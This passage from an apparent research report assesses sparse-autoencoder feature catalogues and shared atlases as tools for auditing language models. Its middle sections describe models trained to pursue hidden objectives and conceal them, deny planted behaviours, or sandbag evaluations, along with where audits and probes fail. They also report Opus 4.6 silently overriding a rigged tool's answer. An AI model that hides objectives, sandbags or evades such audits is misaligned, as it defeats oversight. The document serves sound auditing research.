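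A reader cannot directly compare the decoder vectors of a Gemma feature and a Qwen feature. Residual-stream vectors have 5,376 entries in Gemma 3 27B and 5,120 in Qwen3.5-27B, so the angle between them is undefined. Even if two models' vectors had the same number of entries, they would not be directly comparable, because the hundredth entry in one model does not correspond to the hundredth in the other. A reader can compare the features' labels instead, but this is unreliable because two labelling models may describe the same concept differently or use the same words for different concepts.

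Comparing when features activate works better. Suppose a reader runs the same 10,000 passages through both models and compares one feature from each. Each feature is active on 50 passages, and both are active on 40 of the same ones. That makes 60 passages where at least one of the two is active, so the overlap is 40/60, or 67%. The two features might represent the same concept, or one dictionary might have split up a concept that the other kept whole. The overlap also depends on the dictionaries' settings, because a dictionary that averages 10 active features per token will leave out weak activations that one averaging 100 would record.

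The two releases nearly match in one setting. Both include residual-stream dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 50 active per token, which Gemma Scope 2 provides for four layers of every Gemma model and Qwen-Scope for all layers of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The match seems accidental, but a standard could easily create one on purpose by requiring each developer to include a dictionary with agreed settings, trained on an agreed public text. Readers would still have to match the features themselves, but fewer of the differences they found would come from how developers built their catalogues.

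### What a catalogue costs to build

Google DeepMind says Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Most of the parameters are in the encoders and decoders, each of which has one parameter for each pair of feature and activation dimension. A single large dictionary for the 27B model's residual stream has about 2 × 262,144 × 5,376 parameters, or 2.8 billion. The same calculation gives about 250 billion parameters for all of Qwen-Scope, perhaps a quarter of Gemma Scope 2's total.

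Activations presumably took up most of the storage. At two bytes per number, the residual stream of the 27B model takes up about 670 kilobytes per token across all layers. A billion tokens would fill 670 terabytes, and the residual stream is only one of the positions. Neither company's technical report gives a cost in money.

Labels are cheap by comparison. Decode Research, the small organization behind Neuronpedia, applied for a grant to generate pages and automatic labels for 40 million features from the first Gemma Scope (Manifund, *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*). Paulo and colleagues estimated a cost of $200 per million features, so the labels would cost about $8,000, plus the cost of collecting the example passages.

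Frontier models are much larger than Gemma 3, but size alone need not make the work impossible. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes applying core interpretability techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open trillion-parameter model, in an overnight run. Training several dictionaries for every layer of such a model, as Google did for Gemma 3, would be a far bigger job. But a frontier developer already has the computers and engineers, and it could start with a few layers.

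### Neuronpedia as the shared host

Neuronpedia lists both releases and presents their features the same way. Programs can fetch a feature's record through a free API, and users can upload their own vectors and steer with them. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers complete downloads for some dictionaries and says the team can usually supply others within 48 hours of a request.

In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models and more than five terabytes of data. Its search covered over 50 million entries, less than half the number of SAE features in one version of Gemma 3 27B. Much of Gemma Scope 2 therefore exists as dictionary files without the searchable entries that an atlas also needs. The site also hosts older kinds of data, including data on 8.6 million individual neurons from ten models, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*.

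The site's founder, the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, made its code public in March 2025. Lin (2025) explains in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that anyone can run a copy with their own model and data and can keep it private. A company with a closed model could therefore use the common format without sharing its model, and then decide which pages to make public.

Two catalogues can also differ because different software recorded the activations. In August 2026, Neuronpedia released interp-engine, a program that gives standard names to 34 places where researchers can read or change a model's activations. The team compared its outputs with those of other programs on more than 50 models and found several errors in the others (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). An atlas standard should therefore require developers to name the software and version they used.

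### Who pays for it and who runs it

Neuronpedia's first funding was a $2,500 grant in July 2023. According to *Regranting in 2026*, the two donors behind that grant also gave $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom, who used it to release SAELens, a software library for working with SAEs. SAELens and Neuronpedia now belong to the same organization. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $133,000 for Decode Research in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Neuronpedia's other supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Anthropic.

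Neel Nanda's Manifund profile records another $6,800 for SAELens and related projects. Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and worked on Gemma Scope 2, though the money came from a charitable budget on Manifund, not from Google. People at the companies that supply Neuronpedia's material thus also help fund the site. That is harmless while the site is a research tool, but it would be awkward if a regulator relied on it to judge whether those companies had published enough.

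The team is also very small. The grant application for the 40 million pages named three people: Bloom, Curt Tigges and Lin. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. A funder commenting on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects* regretted that Tigges, the main person with a research background, was leaving, and hoped the researcher David Chanin would fill the gap. Lin wrote in 2025 that collaborations did not scale because the team had too little engineering time, and hoped opening the code would let researchers do more themselves. If every frontier developer had to publish an atlas, a shared host would need a larger and more secure budget than this team has.

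### The models that are missing

Neuronpedia's list of models includes no version of Claude or Gemini. Its only OpenAI models are GPT-2 small, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and a small research model. Neuronpedia does have a set of attribution graphs for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model, which it took from an Anthropic paper. Kimi K2 Thinking is also missing from the list, although its weights are public.

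Outsiders can fill the gaps for open-weight models if they have the computing power. Chanin has trained dictionaries for Gemma 4, the successor to the models in Gemma Scope 2, and Andy Arditi, another independent researcher, has done the same for gpt-oss-20b. A rule requiring developers to publish catalogues would therefore add more for closed models than for open-weight ones, where Google and Alibaba have already published voluntarily.

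## The hidden-objective audit: what a feature catalogue lets outsiders find

The main argument for making developers publish feature catalogues of closed models is that outsiders could find faults the developer missed or hid. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know about it to investigate the model. In the best-known test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective.

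### How Anthropic planted the objective

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to know about flaws in reward models and exploit them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two stages of this training. In the first, the chatbot learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. In the second, the chatbot learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

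To win, an auditor had to identify the objective behind the model's odd behaviour, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors. Noticing only the behaviour itself, such as the large amount of chocolate in the model's answers, was not enough.

Three of the four teams succeeded. All three had the model's weights and training data, and their successful methods included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and had neither its internals nor its training data, which contained the documents about the invented paper. The game alone therefore can't show how much the features helped.

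### What the dictionary contributed

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic replaced them with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may overstate its ability.

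Anthropic described interpretability tools and training-data search as key to winning, but the two were not fully separate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the 2025 agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the synthetic documents. The SAE may have worked mostly as an indirect way to search for incriminating text.

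This is a serious problem for a published atlas, because the developer chooses the text. A developer that doesn't know about a fault has no particular reason to include the passages that would reveal it, and a dishonest one has a reason to leave them out. Training every dictionary on an agreed public text could make this worse, since that text would contain none of the developer's own documents.

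In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the audit with an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE did not reliably raise the agents' win rate in any combination of tools. It had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports did not show that it led them to the idea of reward-model bias, which explains those habits.

Agents with natural language autoencoders did better, winning 12% to 15% of the time without training data. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations, some of which linked the behaviour to known reward-model biases. The autoencoder had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the model under audit and could have inherited knowledge of the synthetic documents. The researchers had also changed the grading rubric to give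 more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rubric undervalued.

The choice of layer mattered too. Autoencoders trained at a later layer yielded features related to specific biases but not to reward models. A catalogue of a single layer, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, could miss a motive just because it covers the wrong layer.

Ordinary text search was hard to beat. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often found the fake Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they treated that data as the source of the problem.

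The 2026 paper also describes a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, and they later found such examples. An outsider with access to the activations might have noticed the same clue, but would have needed Anthropic's training data to confirm the cause.

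Features also helped explain a case in which Opus 4.6 received the answer 492 from a rigged calculation tool but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph built from features indicated that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied more on its own result.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test on versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behaviour into the model using either documents about it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

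An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct. With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective additional tools used another model to write many varied prompts, such as fragments of text to continue. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the investigated model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

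SAEs clearly helped on one of the models that opposed AI regulation, though the average doesn't show it. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAEs. The features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Other tools still did better on this model. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two of the prompt-writing tools.

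In another case, the agent failed to follow up a good clue. The model it was auditing cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may narrow this gap between finding clues and using them. They also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely during training.

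Access to internals can also fail against a determined opponent. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The team could inspect activations but classified only one model correctly, and only two after it was allowed to train them. It tried SAEs only after learning which models had deliberately underperformed.

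Overt sabotage is easier to catch than a hidden objective. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with Anthropic's auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company openly, and did not flag either of two harmless models. If developers can already find overt faults, outsiders would add most by finding hidden ones, where the evidence that features help is weakest.

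### DeepMind's test on harmful intent

An atlas could also help outsiders build a detector for a known danger. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in work published in March 2025, trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. Others were harmless decoys, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used jailbreaks and decoys that had not appeared in training.

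The comparison method was a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to learn a weight for every number in an activation x:

score = w·x + b

The SAE version used feature strengths f in place of x and kept only k of the weights, setting the others to zero. The team hoped that a version using a few meaningful features would generalize better than one using thousands of raw numbers, which might fit accidental patterns in the training data.

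The ordinary probe did better, and was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A single feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts, and training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when the team trained it on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The dictionary had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, so the part of an activation it leaves unexplained can contain what a safety auditor is looking for.

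Partly because of these results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. SAEs had helped the team notice, for example, that its harmful and harmless datasets differed in formatting, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. But SAEs may have only a small advantage in finding such problems, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that promising SAE results kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare them with.

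An important limitation of probes for auditing is that somebody must first suspect a fault and collect examples of it. DeepMind's results are therefore stronger evidence against using a catalogue as an alarm for known faults than against using it to find unexpected ones. Smith and colleagues still thought SAEs were promising for exploring mysterious behaviour, and cited the hidden-objective audit as an example.

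### AxBench and the replies to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested entries from Neuronpedia's catalogue. The researchers sampled 500 feature labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote passages expressing each label's concept, and the researchers measured how well the labelled feature distinguished those passages from others.

They also steered the models with the features. A language model gave each response from 0 to 2 points for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

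score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
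| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The third method takes the average activation on passages with the concept, subtracts the average on passages without it, and uses the result as a direction. It needs labelled examples but no dictionary, and it beat the labelled features on both tasks.

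The last two rows are the most informative for an atlas. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers ignored the labels and chose whichever feature best fitted a small set of examples. The dictionary often contained a better feature for the concept than the one labelled for it. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' weak results. But even the higher figure isn't very impressive, since counting words did almost as well.

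Better detection did not improve steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) suggests that this is because most features either respond to a concept in the input or affect the output, and only a few do both. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs limited to features with a strong effect on output came first among methods that alter activations. At another layer, they reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

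Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. On several of the sites, steering with the features that best predicted a tag worked about as well as LoRA, but still not as well as prompting.

The two replies show that a dictionary can contain good features that its published labels obscure. This doesn't establish that a typical entry is reliable, because the features in both replies were selected before they were tested. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 matches per site from dictionaries of about 131,000 features. Their method also needs the encoder and the model's activations, which a catalogue of labels and examples doesn't include.

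Prompting's lead matters less to an auditor, who steers a model to test a feature's label, than to someone building a product.

### The case against reverse engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, treat DeepMind's results as the latest in more than a decade of disappointments. In one of their examples, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. The top activating examples in an atlas could mislead readers in the same way.

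They argue more broadly that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and that people understand such systems by studying large-scale patterns instead of individual parts. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could explain its behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

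This is a good argument against using an atlas to certify that a model is safe. It is less convincing against using one to look for a particular fault, because an auditor can find a hidden objective without understanding the rest of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent", two months after three teams had found the objective in Anthropic's game. But the 2026 rerun suggests that features contributed less to that success than it seemed at the time.

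Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. This method also requires access to a model's internals, so someone who accepted their critique could still want developers to provide that access, but might ask for activations before a catalogue of features.

### Live access and a static catalogue

In all of these audits, investigators could question a live model, and in most they also had its activations or training data. None tested what a reader could find using only a published catalogue. The same is true of Wu and Che's recovery of planted objectives with a shared atlas, which the next section covers.

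A static catalogue shows which features a model has but not when they are active, which is what reveals a hidden motive. As with Claude 3 Sonnet's features for lying, an entry for reward-model bias would not have proved that the altered Haiku model had the motive. The motive became apparent because descriptions of reward-model bias appeared while the model was writing a recipe.

Outsiders could usually chat with a closed model, for a fee, as well as consult its catalogue. *AuditBench* comes closest to this situation. Its SAE tool gave an agent a fixed list of the features that were most active in each model on 50 generic prompts, and the agent could then question the model. A developer could publish a similar list for every new version of a closed model, or give it privately to contracted assessors. The results suggest that such a list would add little on average but could sometimes point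 an investigator to the right subject.

Even that comparison is imperfect. The agent's chat tools let it set the model's system prompt, which some commercial services don't allow. Goodfire had trained the dictionary for the original Llama model, so it probably had no features specific to the planted behaviours. A developer's own dictionary might do better, depending on its training text. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and agent, so other researchers could test this. They could train new dictionaries on the altered models, then give some investigators only the published entries, some only chat, and some both.

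## A shared feature atlas for several models

Two catalogues of the same model can list different features. An SAE starts from random numbers, and a different set of starting numbers, or seed, can lead to a different dictionary. This makes it harder to compare companies' models feature by feature, because a mismatch between two catalogues might come only from the seeds.

### Two runs on the same model

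Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open research model. Each had 32,768 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the features of one with the features of the other so as to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

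cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner feature, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

By that test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. As more runs were added, the share of features found in at least one other run rose only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which is a bad sign for frontier models.

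Many of the unshared features looked good. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone with only the second dictionary could not tell that the first feature was missing.

The size of the dictionary matters too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives a list of features that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. When they added features from larger GPT-2 small dictionaries to smaller ones, reconstruction often improved, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size.

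But larger dictionaries also combine concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape. A large one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine because only one has to be active at a time, instead of two. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, so a large share of the dictionary did not decompose this way. Still, the result undermines the hope that a big enough dictionary would give one correct list of features.

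### Which features come back

The best data on seeds come from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder vectors, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on ten times as many tokens reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

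The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many. They mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments, and they were rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable features. An atlas that listed only stable features would be more reliable, but it would disproportionately omit rare features, which is a drawback in a safety catalogue.

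As a group, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides this region differently. In an artificial test where they knew the true features, SAEs recovered such a region but not the individual features in it. This doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

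Feature labels could score well even when the SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. But almost no features were stable in that case, so a stability check can catch a failure that label scores miss.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely report consistency. Their reason applies directly to closed models: outsiders can't check the private data on which a developer trains a dictionary, but a feature that recurs across runs is less likely to be an accident of one run. They achieved an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features with TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. This average and the 30% figure measure different things, and an average of 0.80 can include many features with no good match.

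### Attempts to make dictionaries more consistent

Several 2026 papers describe ways to make features more consistent across training runs, usually with some drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new dictionary with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires training several SAEs for each one published.

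In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on large weights. For Pythia 70M, the share of live features that strictly matched across three random seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features died, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have given much of the benefit.

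In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) instead force each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to have a product of exactly 1. This nearly eliminated dead features and made dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds. They also warn that an earlier method, archetypal SAEs, seemed stable only because its runs shared a starting point. A similar problem affects the first Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the collection, so those dictionaries may match more closely than they would with different seeds. If a standard includes stability figures, it should therefore also include how each run was initialized.

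A developer may be able to estimate stability without repeating the training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted which features would reappear from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The most useful statistic was how close a feature's decoder vector lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

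An atlas could print such an estimate next to each label. The classifier worked on other models without retraining, though less well on GPT-2 small than within the Pythia family. The largest model tested had only 410 million parameters. The share of features that were stable across three seeds also depended heavily on the settings, falling from 64% with 64 active features per token to only 3% with 256, partly because most features in the latter dictionary had died.

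### One dictionary for a panel of models

Wu and Che avoid much of this in their reference atlas by training one dictionary and using it for every model. Its features don't have to be the only possible ones, as long as everyone uses the same list. Neuroscientists similarly align individual brains to a template built from many people.

The atlas starts with a panel of models that researchers can already inspect. All of them read the same text, and an encoder E turns their activations h₁ to h₄ into one shared list of feature strengths z. Each model has its own decoder, which turns z back into an estimate of that model's activation:

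z = E(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄)

ĥᵢ = Dᵢ·z

Training minimizes the sum of the four models' unexplained variance:

loss = FVU(h₁, D₁·z) + … + FVU(h₄, D₄·z)

Using FVU instead of the squared error stops a model with large activations from dominating. Researchers then label the features once.

When a new model arrives, the encoder and the labels stay as they are. The auditor runs the panel and the new model on the same text and fits a single new decoder, D*, to make this quantity small:

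FVU(h*, D*·z)

Here h* is the new model's activation. The fitted decoder gives the new model a vector for every feature in the atlas. Whatever it fails to reconstruct is the residual:

r = h* − D*·z

A second, smaller SAE trained on r supplies features for what the atlas missed.

Suppose a passage activates two atlas features with strengths 5 and 4, and the new model's vectors for them are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). The reconstruction is (5, 8, 5). If the real activation is (5, 8, 8), the residual is (0, 0, 3). If a similar residual appeared whenever the model praised a particular brand, the second SAE could learn a feature for it.

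The strengths in z come only from the panel, because the encoder takes no input from the new model. This limits what a regulator could learn from the first part. If all four panel models recognize a phishing request and the new model doesn't, z still shows a strong phishing feature. The new model's own contribution is in its decoder vectors, and Wu and Che use the lengths of these vectors to measure how strongly the model uses each feature.

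Those lengths are hard to interpret on their own. One atlas has a feature for phishing and other deceptive requests, with a support value of 0.59 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Qwen's value is just as low for a feature about robots and machines and for one about phrases such as "allowed him to", so the low number probably reflects how the atlas fits Qwen generally rather than how weakly Qwen represents deceptive requests.

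Two newer designs let each model produce its own feature strengths. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary on four models with about a billion parameters each, and each model can then use it without the others. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) first translates each model's activations into a common form, then trains one SAE on the translated activations. When two models read the same input, an average of about 24 of the 32 active features were the same, and this held for a model added after training. If that worked at frontier scale, it would be closer to what a regulator needs than a feature strength taken from the panel.

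### How well Mistral and Qwen fitted

Wu and Che used five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained two 65,536-feature atlases, one without Mistral and one without Qwen, and then attached the missing model to each. The table gives the unexplained variance and the rise in next-token loss when the atlas's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

| Model | Unexplained, atlas A | Unexplained, atlas B | Rise in loss, atlas A | Rise in loss, atlas B |
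|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 31% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41% | 41% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 38% | 38% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 59% (attached) | 35% | 0.27 (attached) | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 73% (attached) | 0.05 | 1.04 (attached) |

Mistral attached tolerably well, but Qwen attached badly. Qwen's loss rose by 1.04, which means it typically gives the correct next token only about 35% of the probability it gave before. The figure for Mistral, whose loss rose by 0.27, is 76%. Qwen did much better as a member of atlas A, so Wu and Che attribute the gap to its absence from the panel of atlas B.

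That seems right for the gap, but not all of the residual is peculiar to the new model. Even when each model was in the panel, the atlas left 35% of Mistral's variance and 53% of Qwen's unexplained. By that comparison, roughly 60% of Mistral's residual and 73% of Qwen's would have remained if the model had been included. A feature in the residual dictionary may therefore represent something ordinary that the atlas reconstructs poorly for every model.

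The effect of the random seed on the atlas itself also needs testing. Wu and Che trained each atlas three times and found that reconstruction quality varied little, but this doesn't establish that each run produced the same features. A regulator would have to keep one trained atlas as the official version, since retraining could change the list of features.

### Six altered models

To test the residual dictionary, Wu and Che gave both Mistral and Qwen three hidden objectives, one at a time. The altered models promoted a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defended Ptolemy's ancient theory of planetary motion, or inserted praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion. For each altered model, they collected answers to prompts that brought out the objective and to harmless control prompts. They trained a residual dictionary on those answers and ranked its features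 by how much more active they were on answers to the first set of prompts than on answers to the control prompts.

They did this with three seeds for each of the two base models, six runs in all, and a feature for the planted objective ranked first in every run. They also trained two alternatives for Mistral. The best relevant feature had an average rank of 12 (standard deviation 6) in an ordinary SAE for the altered model, and 9 (standard deviation 5) in a dictionary shared between Mistral and Llama. They did not test the alternatives on Qwen.

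The features also controlled the behaviour. Suppressing the top six residual directions cut the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none, while the controls stayed at zero. However, the answers sometimes became generic.

Wu and Che treat ranks of 9 and 12 as failures, but an auditor who read the top 20 entries would usually have found the objective with either alternative. The atlas may also have had an advantage unrelated to the panel, because its residual dictionary was trained on a few hundred transcripts, many of them full of the planted behaviour, while the alternatives were trained on 400 million tokens, which must have been mostly other text. As in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, training text that contains the answer can make an SAE look better at finding it.

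The test was also easier than Anthropic's because the auditors already had prompts that triggered the behaviour every time. Anyone who read the transcripts would have noticed the mousse, and there was no further motive to work out. A harder test of the atlas would use a fault that arose in ordinary training and prompts written by someone who didn't know about the fault.

### Qwen's politics and the choice of panel

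Wu and Che also looked for political differences in the unaltered models by comparing 96 transcripts on political topics with 96 on neutral ones. The atlas features were similar for Mistral and Qwen and covered subjects such as protest, surveillance and elections. Qwen's residual dictionary had a distinctive group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights.

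Suppressing this group reduced Qwen's refusals of the political prompts from 100% to 64%. On a second set of prompts about social issues, the share of answers framed around law and order fell from 100% to 42%. Answers about mathematics, cooking and other unrelated subjects hardly changed. This is decent evidence that the features affect how Qwen discusses politics, at least on these prompts. But each set had only 20 prompts, and the answers were scored with an automated rubric. Other researchers would also have to write their own prompts, because Wu and Che withhold theirs, partly to protect collaborators with ties to countries where the topics are sensitive.

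The features counted as unusual because the panel consisted of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo, which Wu and Che describe as Western-trained. If the panel had included models trained similarly to Qwen, the same framing might have become a shared atlas feature and disappeared from the residual. The finding only compares Qwen with those four models, so it can't establish which framing is neutral.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3 8B and looked for features found in only one of them. Qwen had a feature that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and amplifying it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. If an atlas included Llama among its reference models, readers could mistake a feature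 like that for a normal part of any model.

The same applies to safety faults. If every panel model flattered its users, flattery would be an ordinary entry in the atlas and would not show up in the residual. Wu and Che acknowledge this and recommend naming the panel in every audit report. An official atlas would need more than disclosure, because whoever chose the panel would decide which traits counted as deviations. Publishing results for several panels would at least show which findings depend on the choice of panel.

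Anyone who attaches a model has to run the whole panel, so a public atlas could use only open-weight models in its panel. Frontier models may represent things that none of those models do, and would then attach poorly and leave a large residual. The evidence so far covers only models with up to 9 billion parameters. Attachment also requires the new model's activations, so the developer of a closed model would have to do the fitting or give an outside auditor access.

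### When the model changes

Developers keep updating and replacing their models, and an atlas describes only the version it was built for. If a developer trains a new model from scratch, the old decoder vectors won't work for it, just as Gemma's wouldn't work for Qwen. The developer then needs a new dictionary or, if a shared atlas works well enough, a newly fitted decoder.

An old dictionary can remain usable after smaller changes to a model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Google's dictionary for Gemma 3 1B after setting half of the model's weights to zero. Unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4% with one pruning method and to 7.7% with another. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in blanks rather than writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base model worked about as well on its instruction-tuned version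 as dictionaries trained on that version, except at the deepest layer tested.

Low overall error is weak evidence that an old dictionary still fits an updated model if a few directions dominate the variance. More importantly, the old dictionary has no entry for a concept that the update introduced, though it can still reveal changes in familiar features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and used the published Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to find which existing features each task disrupted. Because the dictionary stayed fixed, any difference in the readings came from the model.

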